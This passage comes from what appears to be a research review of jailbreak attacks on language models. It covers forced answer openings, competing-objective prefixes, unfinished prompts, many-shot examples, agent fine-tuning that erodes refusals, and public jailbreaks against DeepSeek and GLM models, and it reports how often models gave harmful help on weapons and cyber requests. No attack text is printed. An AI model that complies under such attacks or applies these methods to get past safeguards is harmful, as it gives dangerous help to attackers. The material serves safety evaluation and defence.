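| Machine-optimised text after the request, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-optimised text after the request, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
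| Many sampling settings, worst answer kept, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer kept, third request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers that the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The results for forced openings look best partly because the model had been trained on almost exactly this test. It had not been trained on the optimised texts, which still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. Qi and colleagues also say that attackers who adapt to the new training may get around it. Lyu and colleagues found that, with shallow defences generally, a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful. A model therefore needs to be able to recover at any point in its answer, even when the answer began safely.

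More recent training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged order of training that, on three models, suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess the conversation before it commits to an answer. The changes from this training spread over the assessment and peak near the decision. Shallowness therefore results from common training methods, and it may vary greatly between models whose developers use different methods.

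### Competing objectives

An older account, in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), starts from the user's message. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can make these aims conflict, so that the model can't refuse without disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives.

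One class of attack asks the model to begin its answer with particular words. The model tends to obey, because its training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model then tends to continue answering. Another class tells the model not to use the usual wording of refusals. Yildirim's prefix is closer to this class.

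Wei and colleagues tested both techniques on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using only 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. With GPT-4, asking for a particular opening worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) for a neutral greeting and one (3%) with no attack. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers in these three conditions. Instructions against refusal wording worked on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude, and reversing the instructions brought both rates to zero. The control texts were similar in form to the attacks, so the wording clearly mattered. Combinations of several techniques worked far more often, on up to 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude.

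Wei and colleagues describe a second weakness, mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands a kind of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training never covered. This weakness matters less for jailbreak prefixes, which leave the request in plain language. Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and a more capable model can understand more kinds of input that its safety training missed.

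### What the accounts predict for each position

The two accounts are compatible but lead to different expectations. If safety training is shallow, an opening forced into the answer should work on most conventionally trained models, because the attacker has replaced the tokens that training changed. A prefix in the user's message should be less reliable, since the model still generates its own first word. The competing-objectives account also predicts that a forced opening will work, because models tend to continue the text they are given. But it predicts that the success of a prefix in the user's message will depend on the wording and on how strongly the developer trained the model to follow instructions relative to refusing harmful requests. The same prefix could therefore have a large effect on one model and none on another.

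Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested whether the position of a short phrase affects refusal in Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model. Attack success rose substantially on both models when they moved the phrase from the end of the user's message to the start of the answer. To find the cause, they examined the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In Llama, the attack's success rate on one request set was 16.0% before they changed any heads. Amplifying three heads that supported refusal cut it to 4.4%, while amplifying three others that supported continuation raised it to 64.2%. This is good evidence that tendencies to continue and to refuse compete inside the model, although the answers were only 32 tokens long, so the test would have missed a later refusal.

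### Unfinished sentences

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied harmful requests that stop mid-sentence. They tested instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with a smaller check on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Overall, the models produced some harmful content for 26.4% of complete requests and 38.4% of unfinished ones. With a stricter threshold of 0.5 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the rates were 13.8% and 25.0%.

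When the models did refuse, they usually finished the sentence first, so they seem to have needed a natural break in the text. This supports the idea that models tend to continue a text, but it doesn't fit a strict version of the shallow account, because these models could still refuse some way into an answer.

The chat template made a large difference in Llama 3.1-8B. Without it, the success rate rose from 32.9% for complete requests to 57.9% for unfinished ones. With it, the rates were 16.7% and 18.2%. The template's markers between turns let the model start its answer with a refusal, as expected under the shallow account. But Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5% even with the template, apparently because the model still tended to continue the user's unfinished sentence in its own turn.

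Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by training Llama 3.1-8B to refuse after three kinds of unfinished request. The model improved clearly on one kind, and the training mostly did not carry over to kinds it had not included. The same training made Qwen3-4B produce harmful content more often. These results are a reason for caution about recovery training, which Qi and colleagues tested mainly on the kind of opening they had trained against. The evidence on closed models is limited. GPT-4o produced only mildly harmful continuations, and the safety limits on other providers' services, including Claude's, stopped many requests early.

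### Examples as evidence for a harmful mode

A third account treats everything before the request as evidence about how to behave. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Examples of harmful requests with compliant answers shift it towards the harmful mode, and examples of safe answers shift it back:

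log-odds of harmful mode = starting log-odds + sum of the evidence from each example.

Safety training lowers the starting log-odds of the harmful mode but never makes it impossible. Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models that accept both images and text (four from the Qwen3-VL family, and Kimi-VL), plus GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the text-only attack, increasing the number of examples from zero to 12 raised the success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4, from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 21.5% to 61.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B. When the total was fixed at eight examples, the success rate also rose as more of them were harmful.

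These changes are more similar when measured as odds than as percentages. The 12 examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 4 to 7 in all seven models. GPT-5.4 had the lowest success rates throughout but the largest increase in odds, a factor of about 7.3. A low success rate without examples is therefore a poor predictor of how much the examples will raise a model's odds of giving a harmful answer.

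Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to some of their results, and it predicted the others with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. This accuracy is weak support for two distinct modes, because many theories would predict a smooth rise as harmful examples accumulate. The team had also optimised both the examples and the final requests to strengthen the attack. Even the runs with no examples therefore did not use plain requests, and the results don't measure the effect of ordinary examples.

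### Agents that lose their refusals, and a prefix that brings them back

Training can also weaken refusals by accident. In the AAAI conference paper *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) took models that their developers had already trained to refuse and trained them further on harmless agent tasks, some on navigating websites and others on writing and running code. Each cell below gives the rate before and after this training.

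| Model | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
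| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Harmful completion rose in all eight cases, but refusals fell in only six. GLM-4-9B's web agent refused at the same low rate before and after the training, so its rise in harmful completion probably came from greater skill. Llama 3.1-8B's code agent is the clearest case of lost safety, because it completed no more benign tasks than before.

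Qi and colleagues had found a similar effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat, where training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Chat models often open ordinary answers with a fixed friendly phrase, while the training summaries start immediately. Qi and colleagues suspect that learning to drop the phrase forces large changes at the first positions, which also damages the refusal openings. When they limited how much training could change the model's output, mainly at the first five tokens, the harmful rate was only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Agent training may have the same effect, since its examples begin with an action.

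Hahm and colleagues first tried the simplest remedy, starting every response with "I can't". Their Llama web agent then refused all harmful tasks, but its success on benign tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The code agent's success on benign tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%, and it refused only 11.1% of harmful tasks.

Their better method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a sentence or two that makes an agent refuse harmful tasks while still completing benign ones. A language model proposes candidates, the team scores them on both kinds of task, and the best ones guide the next round. PING raised refusals by an average of 66.2 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for code agents, and lowered success on benign tasks by an average of 1.8 points in each group. Even with PING, the Llama code agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks, though this was more than before its agent training.

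The position of the text also mattered here. In the Llama web agent, text at the start of the response led to refusals on 79.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% for text chosen by the same search but placed at the end of the user's message. The shallow account predicts this advantage, which here helps the defender. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69.5% of harmful coding tasks with PING, even though the team had to put the text in the user's message because closed models did not let them write the start of the response. Defenders may need less control over the first words of a model that follows instructions more closely.

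### Differences between models

The same prefix can affect models very differently, possibly because developers train refusals to different depths or give different weight to obedience. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies to a closed model, because the comparison by Qi and colleagues requires the base model and its token probabilities. Open-weight models are easier to examine, and the test of forced openings on 50 of them covers a much wider range of models than the small ones discussed here.

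Training against known jailbreaks could also explain why Yildirim's prefix made Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5-mini refuse more often. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The model resisted every role-play attack and also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play text. A familiar jailbreak can therefore make a model more likely to refuse. None of the explanations predicts which texts will have this effect on which model.

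They explain even less about what an agent does after it accepts a task. With the prefix, GPT 5.2 did much more harmful work, although it refused about as often as without it. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) similarly says that research on refusal mechanisms leaves unclear how a jailbreak that stays in the conversation affects an agent's later use of tools.

DeepSeek 3.2's behavior is harder to explain. According to *HARC*, signals of harm and refusal can return while a jailbroken model is writing its answer, but too late to change the outcome. An agent, however, starts a new message after each tool use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) presents evidence that a model's recognition of harm shows most clearly at the tokens that mark the start of its turn, so each new message should be another chance to refuse. DeepSeek 3.2 did not refuse at any of these points in 176 tasks. The prefix was still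 in the conversation and may have affected the start of every message, or the work already done may have made the model less likely to stop. Removing the prefix after the first step would help to separate these explanations.

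## Forced answer openings tested on 50 open-weight models

Qi and colleagues forced openings on a small model from 2023, which is weak evidence about the much larger open-weight models available now. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published a test of 50 open-weight models from six developers: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Meta (Llama), Moonshot AI (Kimi), OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and Z.ai (GLM). The team obtained harmful answers from every model.

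### The attack and the requests

With a forced opening in place, the model draws its next token from

P(y | x, ŷ),

where y is the next token, x is the request and ŷ is the imposed opening. Refusal words are much less likely after ŷ than they would be straight after x.

Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of opening, most of them new, with five variants of each, for a total of 115 openings per request. None of the 23 kinds relied on how a particular model behaves.

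The main set of requests was ClearHarm (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which contains 179 unambiguously harmful questions, such as how to construct chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It avoids a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an older set, where many of the requests were not harmful.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also reported that attacks succeeded less often on ClearHarm than on earlier sets such as StrongREJECT, but Struppek and colleagues mostly found the opposite for forced openings. On five of six large recent models, the best kind of opening succeeded more often on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. On DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, it worked on 96.1% of ClearHarm requests and 66.8% of StrongREJECT requests. The scoring may explain this, since it rewards usable instructions, and some StrongREJECT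 subjects, such as hate and disinformation, call for fewer instructions.

### Two success rates and a fair baseline

An attack counts as a success only if two judge models agree. One must rate the answer's help with the harmful aim at 4 out of 5 or higher, and the other must label the answer harmful. Neither judge receives the forced opening, so the attacker's words can't be scored as the model's.

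The team reports two rates:

best-kind rate = the highest, among the 23 kinds, of the share of requests on which at least one of that kind's five variants succeeded

any-kind rate = the share of requests on which at least one of all 115 openings succeeded

If one kind of opening worked on half of the requests and another kind worked on the other half, the best-kind rate would be 50% and the any-kind rate would be 100%. The any-kind rate applies to an attacker who can try every opening and recognise a good answer. Someone with no training in chemistry might not recognise one, so the any-kind rate is closer to an upper limit on success than to a prediction of it.

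Repetition alone could produce high rates over so many tries. If a model answers a plain harmful request 2% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 115 independent tries is 1 − 0.98^115, or about 90%. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each plain request 115 times as a baseline. To compare this baseline with the best kind of opening, they divided the tries into 23 groups of five and reported the most successful group, so that both figures benefited equally from selecting the best result.

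### Results by developer

The table gives the results on ClearHarm for the largest or most recent models. For reasoning models, the openings went into the reasoning except where marked in the table.

| Model | Five plain tries | 115 plain tries | Best kind of opening | Any kind of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
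| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the answer | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the reasoning | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

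The paper's text puts Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90% for the best kind of opening, but its own table gives 87.2%.

The models differed far more on plain requests than with forced openings. Without an attack, Kimi-K2-Thinking looked much safer than DeepSeek-R1-0528, at 8.9% against 83.2% over 115 tries, but the openings removed almost all of the difference. The any-kind rate understates the effect on DeepSeek-R1-0528, because repeating plain requests had already raised its rate to 83.2%. With five tries, the openings raised its rate from 53.6% to 96.1%.

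Repetition helped much less on some models than the 2% example suggests. The rate for Kimi-K2-Thinking rose only from 7.8% over five tries to 8.9% over 115. It would have risen to about 85% if the model had the same small chance of answering every request. The model evidently answered a few requests fairly readily and refused the rest almost every time, so a success with a forced opening is unlikely to be luck on a model this consistent.

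Qwen3-Next Thinking appears to be the main exception, but its low rates depend heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. Its best-kind rate was 87.7% and its any-kind rate 95.5% by the scoring judge alone, and 97.2% and 100% by the labelling judge alone. Each judge flagged harmful answers to most requests, but they often flagged different answers. The rule does remove some false alarms. On plain requests to GPT-OSS-120B, the labelling judge flagged at least one answer to 46.9% of requests, while the scoring judge did so for 7.8%. People would have to read the disputed answers to determine whether Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted the openings or the judges had different standards.

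Small gaps between developers mean little, because with 179 requests, a rate near 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The team also ran heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking to save memory, and compression can change how a model behaves.

### Larger models were no safer

Meta's Llama 3 models allow the widest comparison of sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the larger models were better at refusing plain requests. Over five tries, the smallest model gave a harmful answer to 64.2% of requests and the largest to 23.5%. When the team could use any kind of opening, the largest model lost that advantage, and the rates rose to 96.6% for the smallest and 97.2% for the largest.

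Over 115 tries without a forced opening, the base version of the 405-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 95.0% of requests, compared with 67.0% for the trained version. With forced openings, the rates were 98.3% and 97.2%, respectively. Qi and colleagues found that a chat model continues a harmful answer much as its base model would, and these results suggest that this still holds in a model more than 50 times larger.

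In a few Qwen families, larger models were more vulnerable. Among the July 2025 instruction-trained Qwen3 models, the any-kind rate was 85.5% at 4 billion parameters and 96.6% at both 30 billion and 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues saw a similar rise in the reasoning versions and suggest that the architecture might be responsible, because these models use only part of their parameters for each token. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-OSS and the full DeepSeek-R1 also work this way but don't show the pattern. A simpler possibility is that larger models know more and write more detailed answers, which are more likely to score 4 out of 5.

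### What reasoning changed

When an opening was forced into the reasoning of the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models, they usually wrote harmful material in the reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues still count these cases as successes. In the cases they read, the harmful material was typically well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. Counting them makes sense for a downloaded model, because its user can read everything it generates, but would overstate the danger of a hosted model whose provider hides the reasoning. Anthropic hides the reasoning of one current Claude model by default, according to its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

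GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently when the team placed an opening in its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused, so even with all 115 openings the team succeeded on only 25.1% of requests. When the team placed the openings in the visible answer, skipping the reasoning, they succeeded on every request. OpenAI's training seems to have made the model good at catching harmful requests while it reasons, but left the answer itself about as exposed as in other models.

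Reasoning also changed the rate of harmful answers in the plain baselines, but in opposite directions for two models. Over 115 tries, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when it reasoned and 29.6% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the rates were 83.2% with reasoning and 14.0% without. The judges also read the reasoning, and harmful material there probably explains DeepSeek's higher rate. Reasoning can therefore protect a model or add another place for harmful content, depending on how the developer trained it.

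### Differences between kinds of opening

The most effective kind of opening succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests across six large models, and the three least effective averaged less than 20%. One of the simplest kinds, already known from earlier research, averaged 19.6%. A developer who tested a model with only that kind could easily conclude that the model was safe.

No kind of opening worked equally well on every model. The second most effective kind ranged from 30.2% on one model to 92.2% on another, and the third from 11.7% to 96.1%. Chang and colleagues found similar variation among jailbreak templates in the user's message. An attacker can try several openings, and may not need many. *Sockpuppetting*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that three openings had combined success rates of 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama 3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. This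 variation is also a reason to use many openings in recovery training. A defence against abliteration in *INSEP* (2026) uses 86 in training and keeps a separate set for testing.

Struppek and colleagues also wrote openings for two models that had resisted the general ones. With little refinement, a tailored opening placed in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests, compared with 25.1% for all 115 general openings combined. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening reached 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general kind, and a further change raised this to 83.8%. The low rates for these two models in the table are therefore evidence of resistance only to general openings, and an attacker willing to study one model could do much better.

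### How useful the answers were

The team checked whether forced openings also make a model less capable by using them on harmless questions from two standard tests, MATH-500 for mathematics and GPQA Diamond for advanced science.

GPT-OSS-120B normally answered 96.2% of the mathematics questions correctly. Almost every kind of opening placed in the visible answer lowered its accuracy by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The three kinds that worked best across the six models lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points. On the science questions, the average drop was 14.8 points. Most of the loss seems to have come from the model losing the chance to reason, because the tailored opening, which left the reasoning in place, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on science. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on mathematics with most kinds of opening.

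Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning, so an attacker may not care if the model gets worse at mathematics. This is fair for the requests they used, which mostly ask for general information, but less convincing for an attacker who has to adapt a procedure or find out why it failed.

The team also compared forced openings with abliteration. They sent each request five times to an abliterated version of three models, with no opening.

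| Model | Abliterated, five tries | Best kind of opening, five tries | Any kind of opening, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

With five tries each, abliteration did better than forced openings on all three models, and much better on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Struppek and colleagues conclude that abliteration roughly matches an attacker who has every opening available, but in that comparison the abliterated models had far fewer tries.

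GPT-5.2 then judged which method had produced the more detailed answer to each request. It chose the forced-opening answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The team calls this comparison preliminary. The comparison also somewhat favoured the forced openings, since the team compared each method's best answer to each request and the openings had produced many more candidates. The Qwen results are more convincing than the GPT-OSS one because they went against this bias.

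The openings still have a practical advantage because they work on the original model and need very little code, but they are less useful to anyone who can download an abliterated copy. The study is probably most useful for measuring how deep a developer's refusal training goes, and most of the training it examined was shallow by that measure.

Struppek and colleagues note that they did not test highly specialised or technically complex requests, where success rates and answer quality might differ. They relied on automated judges, and a manual check found a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the overall trends. They also did not verify that the harmful answers were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. They expect most to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but their own mathematics results weaken this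 expectation for GPT-OSS-120B when it answers without reasoning. The study predates newer open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's V4 models, and it did not include DeepSeek 3.2, which Yildirim's prefix strongly affected.

### Which providers block forced openings

A provider's server receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the model's, and converts the list into tokens itself. It can reject any list that ends with a model message, which stops the attack before the model processes anything, even if the model's refusals are shallow. A user who runs the model on their own machine controls the conversion and can remove any check.

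OpenAI has long blocked forced openings, or prefilling, in its own service. Ted Sanders, who works there, wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that OpenAI does this for safety even though customers like the control prefilling gives them. He urged Anthropic to do the same. A reply said Anthropic still allowed it partly because the company believed its classifiers could withstand such attacks. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI engineer wrote that prefilling is so effective that it gets around some of the safety training.

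Anthropic later stopped allowing forced openings, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, but says that Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models still accept them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Haiku 4.5 accepts them only when its reasoning is off, and Haiku 5.5 never does. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also reject them, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Haiku 4.5, which resisted Yildirim's prefix so well, is therefore still open to a kind of attack that Yildirim did not try. The Sonnet guide lists "unwanted refusals" among customers' reasons for prefilling, so some customers had evidently been using forced openings to get past refusals of legitimate requests. The guide recommends clear instructions in the user's message instead.

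Several Chinese providers openly offer the feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* documents it for the company's own service, with V4-Pro as the example model. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes an equivalent for Qwen. Huawei Cloud supports it on a service that hosts other developers' models, according to documentation updated in August 2026. These companies present it as a tool for ordinary work such as completing code. Their services may run filters that would catch a harmful answer, so offering the feature does not mean an attack would succeed there.

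Whether a model is exposed to this attack can depend on the service that hosts it. TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, a 2026 article from a security company, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected forced openings for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1-8B. Google's Vertex AI service rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6 but accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Gemini model. GPT-4o accepted them through Microsoft's Azure service, which the testers reached through a proxy, although OpenAI's own service does not allow them. TrendAI also reports that three widely used programs for running open-weight models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) accept forced openings by default, so a company that uses one of them to serve customers has to add its own check.

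When forced openings are blocked, users can still ask for a particular opening in their message, as in the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested, but the model can refuse.

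## DeepSeek and GLM under public jailbreaks

Attackers can use jailbreaks that other people have posted on social media and forums. Testers have tried these public jailbreaks on two Chinese families of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM. DeepSeek's models complied almost every time. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most openly malicious requests even when testers used a jailbreak, but it also did some dangerous work without one.

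Two measures help to describe this difference. Coverage is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses when a user asks plainly. Robustness is the share of those refusals that survive an attack. If the attack makes no difference to the requests that the model was already answering, then

share answered under attack = 1 − (coverage × robustness).

Suppose that model A refuses half of all harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, while model B refuses all of them without a jailbreak and half of them with one. Both answer 50% of harmful requests under attack, but A also answers 50% when no jailbreak is used. A's developer needs to teach it to refuse more kinds of request, and B's developer needs to train it against jailbreaks.

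### DeepSeek from R1 to V4-Pro

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to DeepSeek R1 shortly after its release in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 succeeded, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. With only 50 prompts, DeepSeek R1's true rate could be as low as about 93%, which is still far above the rate reported for o1-preview.

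In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, published a larger comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS and Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models, on requests that included phishing and malware. NIST's 94% is just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so the two sources probably report slightly different measures.

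NIST's announcement is partly political, quoting US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report shows American dominance in AI. But a gap of 86 percentage points is too large for presentation to explain, and a non-profit later found the same weakness in a newer DeepSeek model.

The 94% probably reflects missing refusals as well as refusals that are easy to bypass, since R1-0528 also answered many harmful requests made without a jailbreak in FAR.AI's study of forced answer openings. A jailbreak therefore has fewer refusals to overcome.

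*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes a FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team then tried three attacks on the model.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
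| Public jailbreak, unmodified | 100% | about 15 minutes | User's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Forced answer opening | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer |

V4-Pro refused all of these requests when they were sent plainly, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. A tester who sent only plain requests would have given V4-Pro the highest possible safety rating.

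The attack that used only the user's message did at least as well as the other two. Blocking users from writing the start of the model's answer, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, would therefore have done little to protect V4-Pro.

The public jailbreak targeted DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that stopped refusing altogether under Yildirim's prefix, but it also worked on V4-Pro without any changes. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against this text because it was already circulating, and Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to its safeguards had failed to address this jailbreak. They also point out that people with little skill can reuse one fixed text for many requests, and that a developer cannot repair copies that users have already downloaded. That last point applies less to DeepSeek's own API, which they tested, because DeepSeek could add a filter for a known jailbreak there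 at any time.

The test ran through DeepSeek's API, which openly lets customers write the start of an answer, so it also shows that any filters the company was running in May 2026 did not stop the attacks. The published account is brief and does not explain how the team decided that an answer was harmful. A lenient judge could have inflated the success rates by a few points, but it could hardly have produced a jump from 0% to nearly 100%.

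How much this matters depends partly on what the model can do. A few days earlier, CAISI (2026) had evaluated V4 Pro for ability and cost, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months older. A jailbreak from social media was therefore enough to get harmful help from a model close to the best available the previous summer.

### GLM-5.2 and openly malicious requests

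CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), included jailbreaks. CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive cyber work, such as planning attacks, developing malicious code and evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. CAISI sent the requests to each model first without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

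CAISI used judge models to classify whether each answer fully complied. It also measured detail as the share of keywords relevant to the request that appeared in the answer. The keyword measure is crude because an answer can contain all the right terms and still be wrong.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both with and without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its answers. It may have made the model refuse more often, as Yildirim's prefix did with Claude Haiku 4.5, and a refusal contains few relevant keywords. Another possible reason is that the extra text distracted the model from the request. These public jailbreaks were therefore of little use against GLM-5.2, but the drop in detail is no extra protection, because an attacker would leave out a jailbreak that made answers worse.

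CAISI chose one jailbreak for each model and used it on all the requests. An attacker can instead try every jailbreak on every request, which may work much better, as it did with forced openings on the older GLM-4.7.

Choosing the best of many attacks can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries them all on the same 30 requests. If the results are independent, the most successful jailbreak will on average work on between six and seven requests, or about 22%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another. CAISI did this in its prompt injection tests but doesn't mention a separate set in its description of the jailbreak test. If it used the same requests for both steps, GLM-5.2's low score is slightly more impressive, because the selection would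 have made the model look worse.

### How far 30 requests can go

With 30 requests, each answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model that fully complies with three of them scores 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. If a US model complied with none, GLM-5.2 would have to comply with at least six (20%) for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The sample is large enough to distinguish a model that refuses most requests from one that answers nearly all of them, a difference like that between 8% and 94%. It is too small to rank two models that both refuse most requests, or to detect a jailbreak that helps on one request in 20. CAISI is suitably cautious, calling GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks and "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

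Every request was also a single message that stated a malicious purpose. A model can learn to refuse such requests without learning to refuse the same work when the user leaves the purpose out.

### Work that needed no jailbreak

GLM-5.2 seems to have had this gap. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. In each task, an agent receives a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 did not refuse at any point in any task. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when a request is not overtly malicious.

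Even if a model refused none of 10 independent tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as 31%, and these tasks provide less evidence because they closely resemble one another. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse them, since security researchers write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and nobody in the test had claimed to be a criminal. Coverage always depends on a decision about what a model should refuse, and developers disagree about this for cyber work.

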